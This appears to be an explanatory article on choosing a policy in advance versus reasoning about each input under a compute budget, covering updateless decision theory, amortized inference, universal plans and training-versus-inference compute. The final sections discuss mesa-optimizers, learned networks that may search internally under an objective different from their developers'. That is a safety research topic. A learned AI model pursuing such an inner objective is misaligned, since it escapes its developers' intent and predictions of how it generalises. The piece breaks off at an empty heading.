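# Choosing a policy in advance or reasoning about the input received, under a fixed compute budget

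## What is the difference between choosing a policy in advance and reasoning about the input?

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible input. Any system that responds to inputs, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a chatbot, has a policy, even if nobody has written it down. A designer or a training process can compare whole policies before the input arrives and install the best one. The system can also work out an action after it receives a particular input, in which case its policy is whatever those calculations would produce for each possible input. Machine-learning researchers study this choice mainly in terms of computation, because both methods use it and every system has a limited supply. Decision theorists, who study what makes a choice rational, ask whether an agent should take the action that looks best now or the one that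 follows from the best overall plan.

Consider an assistant that can receive 1,000 distinct messages and has three replies: it can answer, ask a clarifying question, or refuse. A policy without randomness picks one reply for each message, so there are $3^{1000}$ policies, roughly $10^{477}$, and no computer will ever go through the list. Often none needs to. Suppose the value of a reply depends only on the message it answers. Then the expected value of a policy $\pi$ is a sum of 1,000 separate terms,

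$$V(\pi)=\sum_{x}P(x)\,v(x,\pi(x)),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that message $x$ arrives and $v(x,a)$ is the value of giving it reply $a$. Changing the reply to message 17 alters one term and leaves the other 999 alone. The designer can therefore pick the best of three replies for each message in turn, which takes 3,000 evaluations, and the 1,000 winners together make up the best policy. An assistant that waits for its message needs only three evaluations. The shortcut fails if the value of one reply depends on what the assistant does with other messages. If the operator pays a bonus for treating messages 17 and 18 differently, for instance, a reply to message 17 has no score of its own until someone settles the reply to message 18.

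### What a language model computes, and when

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network's arithmetic from input to output, and it gives a probability for each possible next token.

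The model can process all the tokens of an incoming message together, but it has to generate its own text one forward pass at a time (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026), because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain of thought as a technique in which a model generates intermediate steps or explanations on the way to its response. Because each step feeds into later passes, the model can do far more sequential work on a message than a single pass allows.

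The usual unit of cost is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the FLOP that developers spend setting the weights before anyone uses the model. Inference compute is the FLOP spent running the finished model. A standard rule of thumb, which *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses, puts a forward pass at two FLOP per weight per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Long texts cost extra, because the network also relates each token to all the earlier ones, an operation known as attention. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the cost of a token at context length $L$ as

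$$f(L)=2N+4\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,L,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in use and the product after the 4 describes the size of the attention machinery. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six FLOP per weight per token, or $C=6ND$ for a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, an approximation that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) checks against a detailed count.

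Suppose the assistant runs on a model with 13 billion weights, 40 layers and an attention width ($n_{\text{heads}}$ times $d_{\text{head}}$) of 5,120. Training the model on a trillion tokens takes about $7.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Processing a 100-token message and producing one token that selects a reply takes about $2.6\times10^{12}$ FLOP. If the model first generates a 5,000-token chain of thought, the total rises to about $1.4\times10^{14}$ FLOP, which is about 55 times as much but only about two billionths of the compute used for training.

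### Timing, comparison and beliefs

People who contrast "having a policy" with "reasoning about the case at hand" often have several differences in mind at once. One is whether the computation happens before or after the input arrives. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* uses this distinction. A direct optimizer computes a response after it receives the input, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer applies a function from inputs to solutions that it has already learned. In statistics, amortized inference spreads the computation spent on learning over many uses.

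Choosing a policy in advance and reasoning about the input differ in scope as well as timing. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play the board game Hex and was surprised at how easily training compute could replace compute at play time, which had seemed much less demanding. Jones's explanation is that a calculation at play time has to optimise for only one case, while training has to optimise over the whole distribution of cases. In the running example, the calculation covers one message and the training covers a thousand. Many systems do both. AlphaGo, the Go program, used a learned policy to suggest promising moves and then searched from those, and a language model with a chain of thought combines weights set months earlier with tokens generated in response to the input. Millidge regards chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimization.

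Separately, the computation can compare either the three replies to message 17 or complete policies, each of which assigns a reply to all 1,000 messages.

Updateful and updateless choices also weigh outcomes using different beliefs. Suppose 1 percent of the assistant's users are malicious, a malicious user sends message 17 with probability 1 in 10, and any other user sends it with probability 1 in 1,000. The chance that the user is malicious is 1 percent before a message arrives and about 50 percent after message 17 arrives, since $0.01\times0.1$ and $0.99\times0.001$ are nearly equal. An updateful choice takes the reply that is best given the 50 percent chance, while an updateless choice takes the reply prescribed by the policy that was best given the 1 percent chance.

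The updateless assistant takes the evidence in message 17 into account and does not treat its sender as almost certainly harmless. When the designer scores a policy by the earlier beliefs, the reply to message 17 affects the score only in the cases where message 17 arrives. The probability that a malicious user sends it is 0.001, and the probability that anyone else does is 0.00099, so harm and benefit get the same relative weight as they do after updating. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* says more generally that the two principles give identical policies in normal problems and can differ only where the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given other inputs.

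### Why the three come apart

The standard definitions make this confusion more likely. According to LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described on that forum, picks the mapping from observations to actions that is best by the agent's prior beliefs. The entry contrasts UDT with causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the outcome. Both of these pick the best current action by the beliefs the agent holds after observing. Because UDT differs from them both in what it compares and in which beliefs it uses, a reader can easily assume that it also differs in when the agent chooses, which is not part of the definition.

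Timing is the easiest difference to separate from the others. With only 1,000 possible messages, the designer can take any calculation that the assistant could run after receiving a message, run it in advance for each message, and store the results. The designer could take each message in turn, suppose that it has arrived, update on it, and enter the best reply in a table. At message 17 the designer would reason from 50 percent, as a deliberating assistant would. The finished assistant would only look up replies, but each entry would come from an updateful choice between three single replies, and nobody would have compared two policies. Such a table is impossible for a real chatbot, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different messages of 100 tokens. Developers instead train a function that generalises, which changes the accuracy of the stored answers but not the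 kind of choice they record.

The reverse arrangement is possible too, and the two versions of UDT show how. In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is an algorithm that receives an input and only then works out its output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the calculation. On receiving message $x$, the algorithm, UDT1, gives each reply $a$ the score

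$$EU_x(a)=\sum_{h}M(x,a,h)\,U(h),$$

and returns the reply with the highest one. Here $h$ is a complete history of everything the agent cares about, $U(h)$ is how good that history is, and $M(x,a,h)$ is the probability that $h$ would be the actual history if the algorithm returned $a$ on input $x$. The sum still includes histories in which $x$ never arrives. The message tells the algorithm which of its outputs to set, and it eliminates no possibilities. So UDT1 computes after the input, compares single replies, and weighs them by the earlier beliefs.

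Dai's revision, UDT1.1, changes only what the algorithm compares. It scores whole policies,

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{h}M(\pi,h)\,U(h),$$

and then returns whatever the best policy prescribes for the message received. In a comment on *UDT1.01*, Dai recalls having assumed that the best overall strategy would somehow fall out of choosing the best output for each input, without ever writing the overall optimisation into the original description. No input appears in the new formula. As McAllister observes, an agent that remembers the winning policy never has to calculate expected utilities again, so it can do all the work in advance. It can equally do all the work late. An assistant could receive message 17, set it aside, find the best complete policy by its earlier beliefs, and only then look up the entry for message 17. A comment below Dai's original post proposes something similar: on receiving an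 input, the algorithm should ask what an ideal lookup table, built by a creator with ample time and computing power, would contain for that input, and return the entry.

An operator can also compare whole policies using updated beliefs instead of the earlier ones. For example, they might see message 17, conclude that malicious users are more common than expected, and rewrite the assistant's entire rulebook, as organisations often do after an embarrassing incident.

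An agent can reason after receiving an input using the beliefs it held beforehand, but only if it still has those beliefs. Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* treats this as a drawback of UDT, which needs a prior from somewhere, while causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs. Demski also rejects the view that the theories simply answer different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best action. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose, so advice that sets one decision against the rest is bad even for the decision at hand. This dispute is about which beliefs to use and what to compare, and it would remain even with unlimited computation.

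### What "fixed budget" can mean

Computation does cost something, and authors who write about a fixed budget are not all holding the same quantity fixed.

Some compute budgets cap training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* is the best-known case. It fixes $C=6ND$, so a model with more parameters ($N$) must train on fewer tokens ($D$), and the problem is to find the best balance between the two. Reasoning after the input arrives doesn't count toward this kind of budget.

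Others cap the compute for each query. *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety, allowed its models at most 65,536 generated tokens per turn and five steps per episode. A cap like this doesn't count compute spent in advance. It also limits FLOP only roughly. For the 13-billion-weight model above, lengthening a turn from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens multiplies the FLOP by about 6.5 rather than 4, because attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer. A small model also uses fewer FLOP per token than a large one, so a FLOP cap that allows one attempt by a large model may allow ten by a model a tenth of the size. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) sets separate caps on training and inference, and allows smaller models more attempts under the inference cap. It finds that developers who know the inference budget should choose a different model size and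 amount of training data than they would if they considered only training compute.

Advance work and later reasoning compete for the same FLOP only when the cap covers their sum. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a simple version, $C=Nc_N+kc_k$, in which $N$ is now the number of training samples, $k$ is the number of attempts at inference, and $c_N$ and $c_k$ are their unit costs. For a deployed model the sum has to run over its whole lifetime. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) adds the cost of training to the cost per token of use times the number of tokens the developers expect the model to process, and compares models at 20 billion, 200 billion and 2 trillion such tokens. Leaving attention aside, the total is

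$$C_{\text{total}}=6ND+2ND_{\text{inf}},$$

where $N$ is again the number of weights and $D_{\text{inf}}$ is the number of tokens processed in use. The two terms are equal when the model processes three tokens in use for each token of training. Since $N$ appears in both, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, counting use favours smaller models trained on more data.

The best split between training and inference compute depends on how well one can replace the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* finds that if a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten, reaching a given performance takes the least total compute when the two are equal. If a roughly threefold increase in training compute gives the same reduction, two thirds of the total should go to training.

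Under a lifetime cap on compute, deliberation also reduces the number of messages the assistant can answer. Running the 13-billion-weight assistant for 20 billion tokens adds less than 1 percent to the compute used in training, while running it for 2 trillion adds two thirds. Those 2 trillion tokens would cover about 20 billion messages if the assistant replied directly, but only about 390 million if it wrote a 5,000-token chain of thought each time.

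## When is it cheaper to learn the answers in advance?

Planning researchers argued over this question for robots in the late 1980s. A classical planner took a starting state and a goal and produced a sequence of actions, which an unexpected event could make useless. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) described a planner that took only the goal. It produced a "universal plan" that listed a reaction for every situation the designer anticipated, and the robot used only the reactions for situations it encountered.

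Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, an article in the Winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*, objected that a complete plan of this kind would be far too big to store. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to actions the robot can carry out immediately, so "stop and think" is not allowed as an entry. A robot with $n$ on-off sensors can face $2^n$ situations. If it has $a$ actions and can take any combination of them, there are $2^{a2^n}$ possible plans. Now suppose the designer stores the plan as a circuit of $g$ logic gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 types of gate to choose from, and each of the $2g+a$ connections can come from any gate or sensor, so there are at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits of that size. Every plan needs its own circuit, which requires

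$$16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}\;\ge\;2^{a2^n},$$

and this forces $g$ to grow roughly as fast as $2^n$. Even if the circuit decides only whether to act at all ($a=1$), a typical plan takes about 20 million gates with 30 sensors and about $10^{16}$ with 60. The argument ignores the cost of working out the entries and counts only the space they fill.

Ginsberg's best-known example was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than $9!$, or 362,880, possible arrangements. In another example, a baby keeps moving the blocks. The robot might sensibly respond by carrying two blocks at once or by shutting the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is.

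In the same issue, Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the count applies to arbitrary functions, while real tasks have structure. The counting argument would also show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks, and ran it with 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements. Its central circuit had 152 gates. Blockhead tracks a few markers on the image. For example, to find the bottom of a stack, it places a marker on a block, moves the marker down until it reaches the table, then moves it back up one step. It doesn't need to distinguish arrangements that call for the same next move.

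Blockhead refutes the idea that a large number of situations always requires a large plan. But its small stored policy was enough because the program also did some computation after the input arrived, including moving markers around the scene. The count of 152 gates also excludes the visual system, which took block positions straight from the simulation's data.

Schoppers and Ginsberg disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as a way to use more storage to respond faster, and called both extremes undesirable. Ginsberg did not object to planning in advance for all the reasonably likely contingencies. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that cover every situation from caches that hold the results of earlier planning for some of them.

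A decade later, *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) proved that universal plans cannot, in general, always reach the goal when it is reachable while their size and running time both grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which most complexity theorists believe. Dropping the limit on size makes the problem trivial, because the robot can quickly look up its next action in a gigantic decision tree. Dropping the limit on running time does too, because a short program can find the shortest plan from the current state, take its first step, and start again. The plan has to be the shortest, because a program that accepts any valid plan can end up switching the same thing on and off forever.

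### From separate solutions to one learned function

These results concern the worst case. When similar inputs have similar answers, a designer can use that similarity to train a function instead of writing out a table. Amortized inference does this for problems where a system must infer something hidden from what it observes, such as the cause of a symptom.

Call the $i$-th input $x_i$, and let $\lambda$ be the list of numbers that make up an answer. A score $\mathcal{L}(x_i,\lambda)$ measures how good the answer is. Solving each input separately means finding

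$$\lambda_i^*=\arg\max_{\lambda}\;\mathcal{L}(x_i,\lambda).$$

In practice a program starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, $\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i+\alpha\nabla_\lambda\mathcal{L}(x_i,\lambda_i)$. The gradient $\nabla_\lambda\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The program may need thousands of steps, and it starts over with each new input.

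Amortized inference replaces all these separate searches with one. A function $f$ with adjustable numbers $\phi$, usually a neural network, maps any input to an answer, and training looks for

$$\phi^*=\arg\max_{\phi}\;\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(x_i,f_\phi(x_i)\big).$$

The sum runs over many training inputs, but after training, a new input needs only one evaluation of $f_{\phi^*}$. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) contrast the two procedures in this way in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, and credit the idea of an amortized set of parameters to Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, had already used the phrase "amortized inference" for doing computation up front to answer many queries quickly.

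Standard inference algorithms are "memoryless", meaning that they do as much work the second time they receive a question as the first. Gershman and Goodman tested whether human reasoning is like this. They told 146 people about an army whose officers the enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if the officer's superior had defected and 0.3 otherwise. The participants judged how likely particular officers were to defect, and the answer to one question could be used to work out the answer to a harder one. Among those who got the easier question first, their answer to it helped to predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). Among those who got it afterwards, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster, relative to a similar question with no reusable part, if the easier one had come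 first. The experiments show people saving work across related questions, although the correlation is modest and reusing a stored result is simpler than training a function.

The same approach works outside statistics. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) applies it to any family of problems in which a program has to find the answer $y$ that minimises an objective $f(y;x)$. Amos distinguishes two ways to train the function. A developer can train it to reproduce the solutions to many examples, which means solving those examples first, or score its own outputs with $f$, which requires no solved examples. Using a network trained on images of handwritten digits, Amos found that solving a batch of 1,024 inference problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while the learned function reached solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. At those speeds, a million batches would take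 about three months from scratch and about seven minutes with the learned function.

### The break-even point

Suppose that learning costs $T$ once and $c$ for each query afterwards, while reasoning afresh costs $d$ per query. After $n$ queries the learned function has cost $T+cn$ and fresh reasoning has cost $dn$. The learned function is cheaper once

$$n>\frac{T}{d-c},$$

provided that $d$ is larger than $c$. If it isn't, learning never pays.

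Suppose learning takes $T=10^{21}$ FLOP, the learned function takes $c=10^{12}$ FLOP per query, and reasoning takes $d=10^{14}$. The difference $d-c$ is $9.9\times10^{13}$, so the break-even point is about 10.1 million queries. For a million queries, reasoning would take $10^{20}$ FLOP, a tenth of the compute needed for learning. For 100 million, reasoning would take $10^{22}$ FLOP and learning $1.1\times10^{21}$ in total, about a ninth as much. Reducing $c$ would barely change the break-even point, because $c$ is already only 1 percent of $d$. Halving $d$ would roughly double it, to about 20 million queries.

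For a language model, $T$ should include only the extra training compute that the assistant needs before it can reply directly as well as it would have replied after reasoning. Training that both methods require cancels out, since an assistant that writes a chain of thought also needs trained weights. One way to do the extra training is to distil finished reasoning into the weights.

"As well as" is a strong condition, and a learned function often falls short of it. Suppose it gets an extra fraction $\delta$ of queries wrong, compared with fresh reasoning, and that each error does as much harm as spending $K$ FLOP. The number $K$ is a price: the most compute an operator would spend to avoid one error. The condition becomes

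$$n>\frac{T}{d-c-\delta K}.$$

If the learned function gets an extra 1 percent of queries wrong, the break-even point depends on how much harm each error does. When someone can detect every error without extra compute and rerun the query with fresh reasoning, $K$ equals $d$ and the break-even point barely moves, from 10.1 to 10.2 million queries. If an error is as bad as spending $5\times10^{15}$ FLOP, or 50 rounds of reasoning, the break-even point doubles to about 20 million. At 99 rounds or more, the errors cancel the whole saving and the learned function never catches up. Learning in advance therefore suits frequent questions where mistakes do little harm, while a rare question is usually worth reasoning about when it arrives if a mistake would be serious.

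The formula also assumes that the queries stay much the same. If they change so quickly that developers have to spend $T$ again every 5 million queries, the learned function in the example never saves as much compute as its training used. A learned function is also likely to make more errors on some queries than on others. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) propose that people learn to infer by adapting to the questions they usually meet. The researchers could make people give too little weight to either new data or the background probabilities by changing the mix of questions in an experiment.

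### How much accuracy the shared function loses

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this loss directly. A variational autoencoder has two networks. The generator turns a short list of hidden numbers $z$ into an image $x$, and the encoder estimates which hidden numbers could have produced a given image. The right answer is a probability distribution $p(z|x)$, but calculating it normally takes too much computation, so the encoder returns a simpler distribution $q$. Often this is a bell curve for each hidden number, with no correlations between them. The score $\mathcal{L}[q]$ equals $\log p(x)$ minus a measure of how far $q$ is from $p(z|x)$.

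The encoder can lose accuracy in two ways. The simpler kind of distribution may not include the right answer, and the encoder may not find the best distribution that it does include. If $q^*$ is the best distribution of the permitted kind for a particular image, the total loss is

$$\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}[q]=\underbrace{\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*]-\mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

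Solving each image separately removes the amortization gap but doesn't change the approximation gap. Cremer and colleagues found $q^*$ this way, adjusting the mean and variance of each bell curve for one image at a time until the score stopped improving. This was so slow that they used only 1,000 images from each of the two simpler collections and 100 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that they had reduced to three bits per pixel. The gaps below are in nats per image (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

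| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit version | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

Sharing one function accounted for a larger share of the loss on harder images. All of these images came from the training set, so the encoder's results were suboptimal even on inputs it had already seen. The loss on CIFAR was still small, at 37.47 nats, or about 4 percent of the magnitude of the total score of −869 nats. The networks were also tiny by later standards, so the trend is more informative than the size of the losses.

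Using a more flexible family of distributions had mixed effects on the amortization gap. On CIFAR, the approximation gap fell to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was 42.12. When Cremer and colleagues kept an MNIST generator fixed and retrained deliberately weak encoders for it, the flexible families cut the amortization gap from 43.22 nats to about 13, because the parameters that make the distribution more flexible also add to the encoder's capacity. Widening an encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units also reduced the amortization gap, from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, however, a large encoder overfitted its training images and did noticeably worse on new ones.

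Another remedy is to start from the learned answer and improve it for the input at hand. The networks of Marino and colleagues take the current answer and its gradient, propose a better answer, and repeat. An ordinary encoder is the special case with one step. On MNIST, repeated refinement lowered the average negative log-likelihood, a measure of misfit, from an ordinary encoder's 84.14 nats to 83.84. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 5.823 to 5.64 bits per input dimension. These figures measure the fit of the whole model, which was trained together with its encoder, so they are only indirect evidence about the amortization gap. But the generators had the same design in both cases, which suggests that the improvement came from better inference. The refining network also reached better answers than conventional optimizers, in fewer steps.

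Refinement uses extra computation on every query. In the break-even formula, it raises $c$ and lowers $\delta$, so another step is worthwhile as long as preventing the errors is worth more than the computation the step uses. Amos calls such methods semi-amortized and recommends them when a purely learned function does badly. According to Amos, pure amortization tends to work best when the solutions are predictable, the inputs do not vary too widely, and an answer consists of at most a few thousand numbers.

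### Inputs unlike the training data

Average loss on familiar images is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar inputs, where Beren Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to differ in kind. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that a direct optimizer, which searches for a response to the input it has received, can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour if it has enough compute. A chess program that searches can play any position well given only the rules and a great deal of time. An amortized optimizer has to see millions of games, and in a strange position it can only extend the pattern of the solutions it learned from. With unlimited compute, the direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortized one would produce the best possible prediction of what a solution in its training data would look like.

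Millidge concludes from this that an amortized system should behave much as it did in training and change predictably as it grows, which would help safety by making sudden jumps in ability less likely. Direct search needs a great deal of compute when there are many possible actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the system can observe only some of what matters. Millidge therefore thought a mostly amortized hybrid was the most likely design for advanced AI, but was highly uncertain.

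One reader challenged the post's argument by pointing out that a developer with more compute can use it to generate more experience, so the training data need not stay fixed. An amortized agent could then learn the same unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would have found. Another reader asked how anyone could predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from trends on familiar ones, when nobody can list all the ways an input might be unfamiliar.

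The most serious objection is that a learned function may itself contain search. One commenter argued that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of feed-forward networks (those that compute their output in a single pass, without loops) is large enough that some of them may search internally. The commenter added that language models imitate goal-directed people well, which suggests that something close to search is already happening inside them. Another reader replied that a network could have learned many rules of thumb that produce goal-directed behaviour without search. Millidge accepts in a postscript that a network could search internally, but thinks powerful versions would be hard to build in a pass of fixed length. If training does produce search inside a network, developers can no longer infer how it will generalise from the fact that it was learned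 in advance.

Another comparison from the comments is cleaner because it holds the goal constant. Developers often have a reward model, a network that scores answers. They can use it to train a language model until its first answer scores well, or they can leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers to each query and keep the highest-scoring one. Training amortizes the search, while generating many answers repeats it for every query. Optimizing too hard for an imperfect score eventually makes the answers worse by the standard the score was meant to measure, and the commenter noted that this decline follows a different curve for each method. Those measurements used familiar kinds of input, so they show that the two methods can fail differently, but not which is safer on unfamiliar input.

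## How should a training budget be split between tuned responses and the ability to search?

Training can give a network good responses to particular kinds of case, or a general ability to search for a response once a case arrives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) offers a toy model of how training would divide a budget between the two. A network that searches, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, needs an objective for ranking its candidate responses, and that objective may differ from the one its developers had in mind. Because of this safety concern, Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know which tasks would lead training to produce a mesa-optimizer.

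### The toy model

The model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. A process that picks the best of 1,024 policies applies ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that reaching a given standard in an environment always takes a minimum number of bits, which can come from the training process or from the trained network.

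Suppose there are $N$ kinds of case, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a network that can apply $x$ bits of its own to each case uses up $f(x)$ of them. The other $P-f(x)$ bits go into tuning the network's responses, and training has to spread them over all $N$ kinds. The network's own search goes entirely into the case in front of it, so each case receives

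$$B(x)=\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

One more bit of search ability adds a bit to every case and takes away $f'(x)/N$ bits of tuning, where $f'(x)$ is the training cost of that extra bit. The total is largest when

$$B'(x)=1-\frac{f'(x)}{N}=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad f'(x)=N.$$

Adding one bit of tuning for every kind of case always takes $N$ bits of the training budget. Search ability is the better use of the budget until adding another bit of it also takes $N$ bits. This assumes that each bit of search ability takes more of the budget than the last, and $f(x)$ can never exceed $P$.

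For example, take $P=10{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$. Then $f'(x)=2x$, and the best $x$ is $N/2$, up to a cap of 100 bits, where search ability uses the whole budget.

| Kinds of case | Best $x$ | Tuning per case | Total per case | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 (the cap) | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search ability is hardly worth having when there are 20 kinds of case, but with 1,000 it gives each case ten times as many bits as tuning could. The cap applies when there are 200 or more kinds of case.

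The best split also depends on the shape of $f$. If each bit of search ability took the same 50 bits of training, the whole budget should go to tuning when there are fewer than 50 kinds of case, and to search when there are more. Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified.

The condition $f'(x)=N$ does not include $P$, so once the budget is large enough to avoid the cap, any further training should go into tuning. With 100 kinds of case, raising $P$ from 10,000 to 100,000 leaves search at 50 bits and raises tuning from 75 to 975 bits per case. Search's share of the total falls from 40 percent to about 5 percent.

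Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. Plants evolved simple responses because natural selection had to act across a huge range of situations. Animals with nervous systems can work out a response to something none of their ancestors met. The researchers acknowledge that their model is simplified. $N$ is vague, since an environment with the same broad features every time but random details could count as one kind of case or as millions. They also assume that $f$ does not depend on $N$, on the grounds that an optimization procedure looks much the same wherever it is applied.

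### Adding a charge for use

Running the network is free in this model. The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds a charge. Suppose that people will use the network $M$ times, and that each bit of search on each use comes out of the same budget $P$. All the uses together cost $Mx$, so each kind of case receives

$$\frac{P-f(x)-Mx}{N}+x,$$

which is largest when

$$f'(x)=N-M.$$

Another bit of search now takes $f'(x)$ to build and $M$ to run, while another bit of tuning for every kind of case still takes $N$. Run-time search is therefore worthwhile only when there are more kinds of case than uses, even if building it takes no compute. In the example with 100 kinds of case, 40 uses reduce the best $x$ from 50 bits to 30 and the total from 125 to 109. With 100 uses or more, the best $x$ is zero. Heavy use favours preparation here for the same reason that it lets a learned function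 make up for the compute used to train it.

The extension assumes that a bit takes the same amount of compute in training and in use. If a bit in use takes $r$ times as much, the condition becomes $f'(x)=N-rM$. If $r$ is 1/1,000, search could still be worthwhile with almost 1,000 uses for each kind of case. But the compute per bit also depends on how the network searches. Picking the best item from a list takes $2^x$ evaluations to gain $x$ bits, so 10 bits take about a thousand evaluations and 30 take about a billion. Finding $r$ for a real system takes an experiment like Jones's, which traded training compute against play-time compute in Hex.

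The vagueness of $N$ becomes a practical problem for a chatbot that receives billions of messages. If most messages call for similar treatment, they far outnumber the kinds of case. If nearly every message needs its own policy, there are about as many kinds of case as messages, or more, and the extension allows some search.

### Whether training would find search

An ideal training process would find the best split, but real training may not. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reduces the error in small steps. A search procedure may be useless until most of it is in place, in which case no small step towards it reduces the error. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Suppose, in the example above, that search ability does nothing until training has put 2,500 bits into it, so that $f(x)=2{,}500+x^2$. Search is then worthwhile only above 100 kinds of case,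 and a process that takes only immediately useful steps might never develop it.

They also expect a penalty on running time to discourage search. A network that searches does work at run time that training could have done in advance, so the penalty would push training towards rules of thumb. They even conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

A preference for short programs would have the opposite effect. Writing out every turn of a long maze takes far more space than a general maze-solving procedure. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a procedure that solves every maze, even if it trained on only one.

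Vendrov disputes this argument about length in a 2022 post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Human programmers write short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search with a simple test at the end. Deep learning starts from a fixed amount of computation and looks for the weights that make the best use of it. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. If it uses these to evaluate candidates that it then rejects, it has less left for a better direct rule. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions enough to make up for the loss.

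Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where a direct rule may have no shortcut to use. Each random maze is a new kind of case in the toy model, so the two arguments agree about such tasks. They disagree about ordinary tasks, where one rule of thumb can cover many kinds of case and the toy model's assumption that each kind needs a completely different policy is false.

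Much of the debate below the post was about what counts as search. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. One commenter meant any procedure that accepts a broad range of problems and returns solutions, and considered listing candidates the least efficient way to do it. The commenter pointed out that people working on hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov replied that such reasoning is not very search-like, and gave AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, as an example of superhuman strategy that probably doesn't involve comparing many options. Another commenter expected networks to learn many rules of thumb and use them to search more efficiently. John Wentworth, whose defence of the length argument Vendrov had quoted, similarly answered that some heuristics are useful for almost any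 problem, which would make general search require less computation than Vendrov supposed.

The objection based on limited computation is strongest for a single forward pass and weaker for a model that can keep intermediate results in a chain of thought. Hubinger and colleagues listed the ability to save and recall information among the features that make search more likely, because it relaxes the limit on running time.

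### What happens when training tasks become more varied

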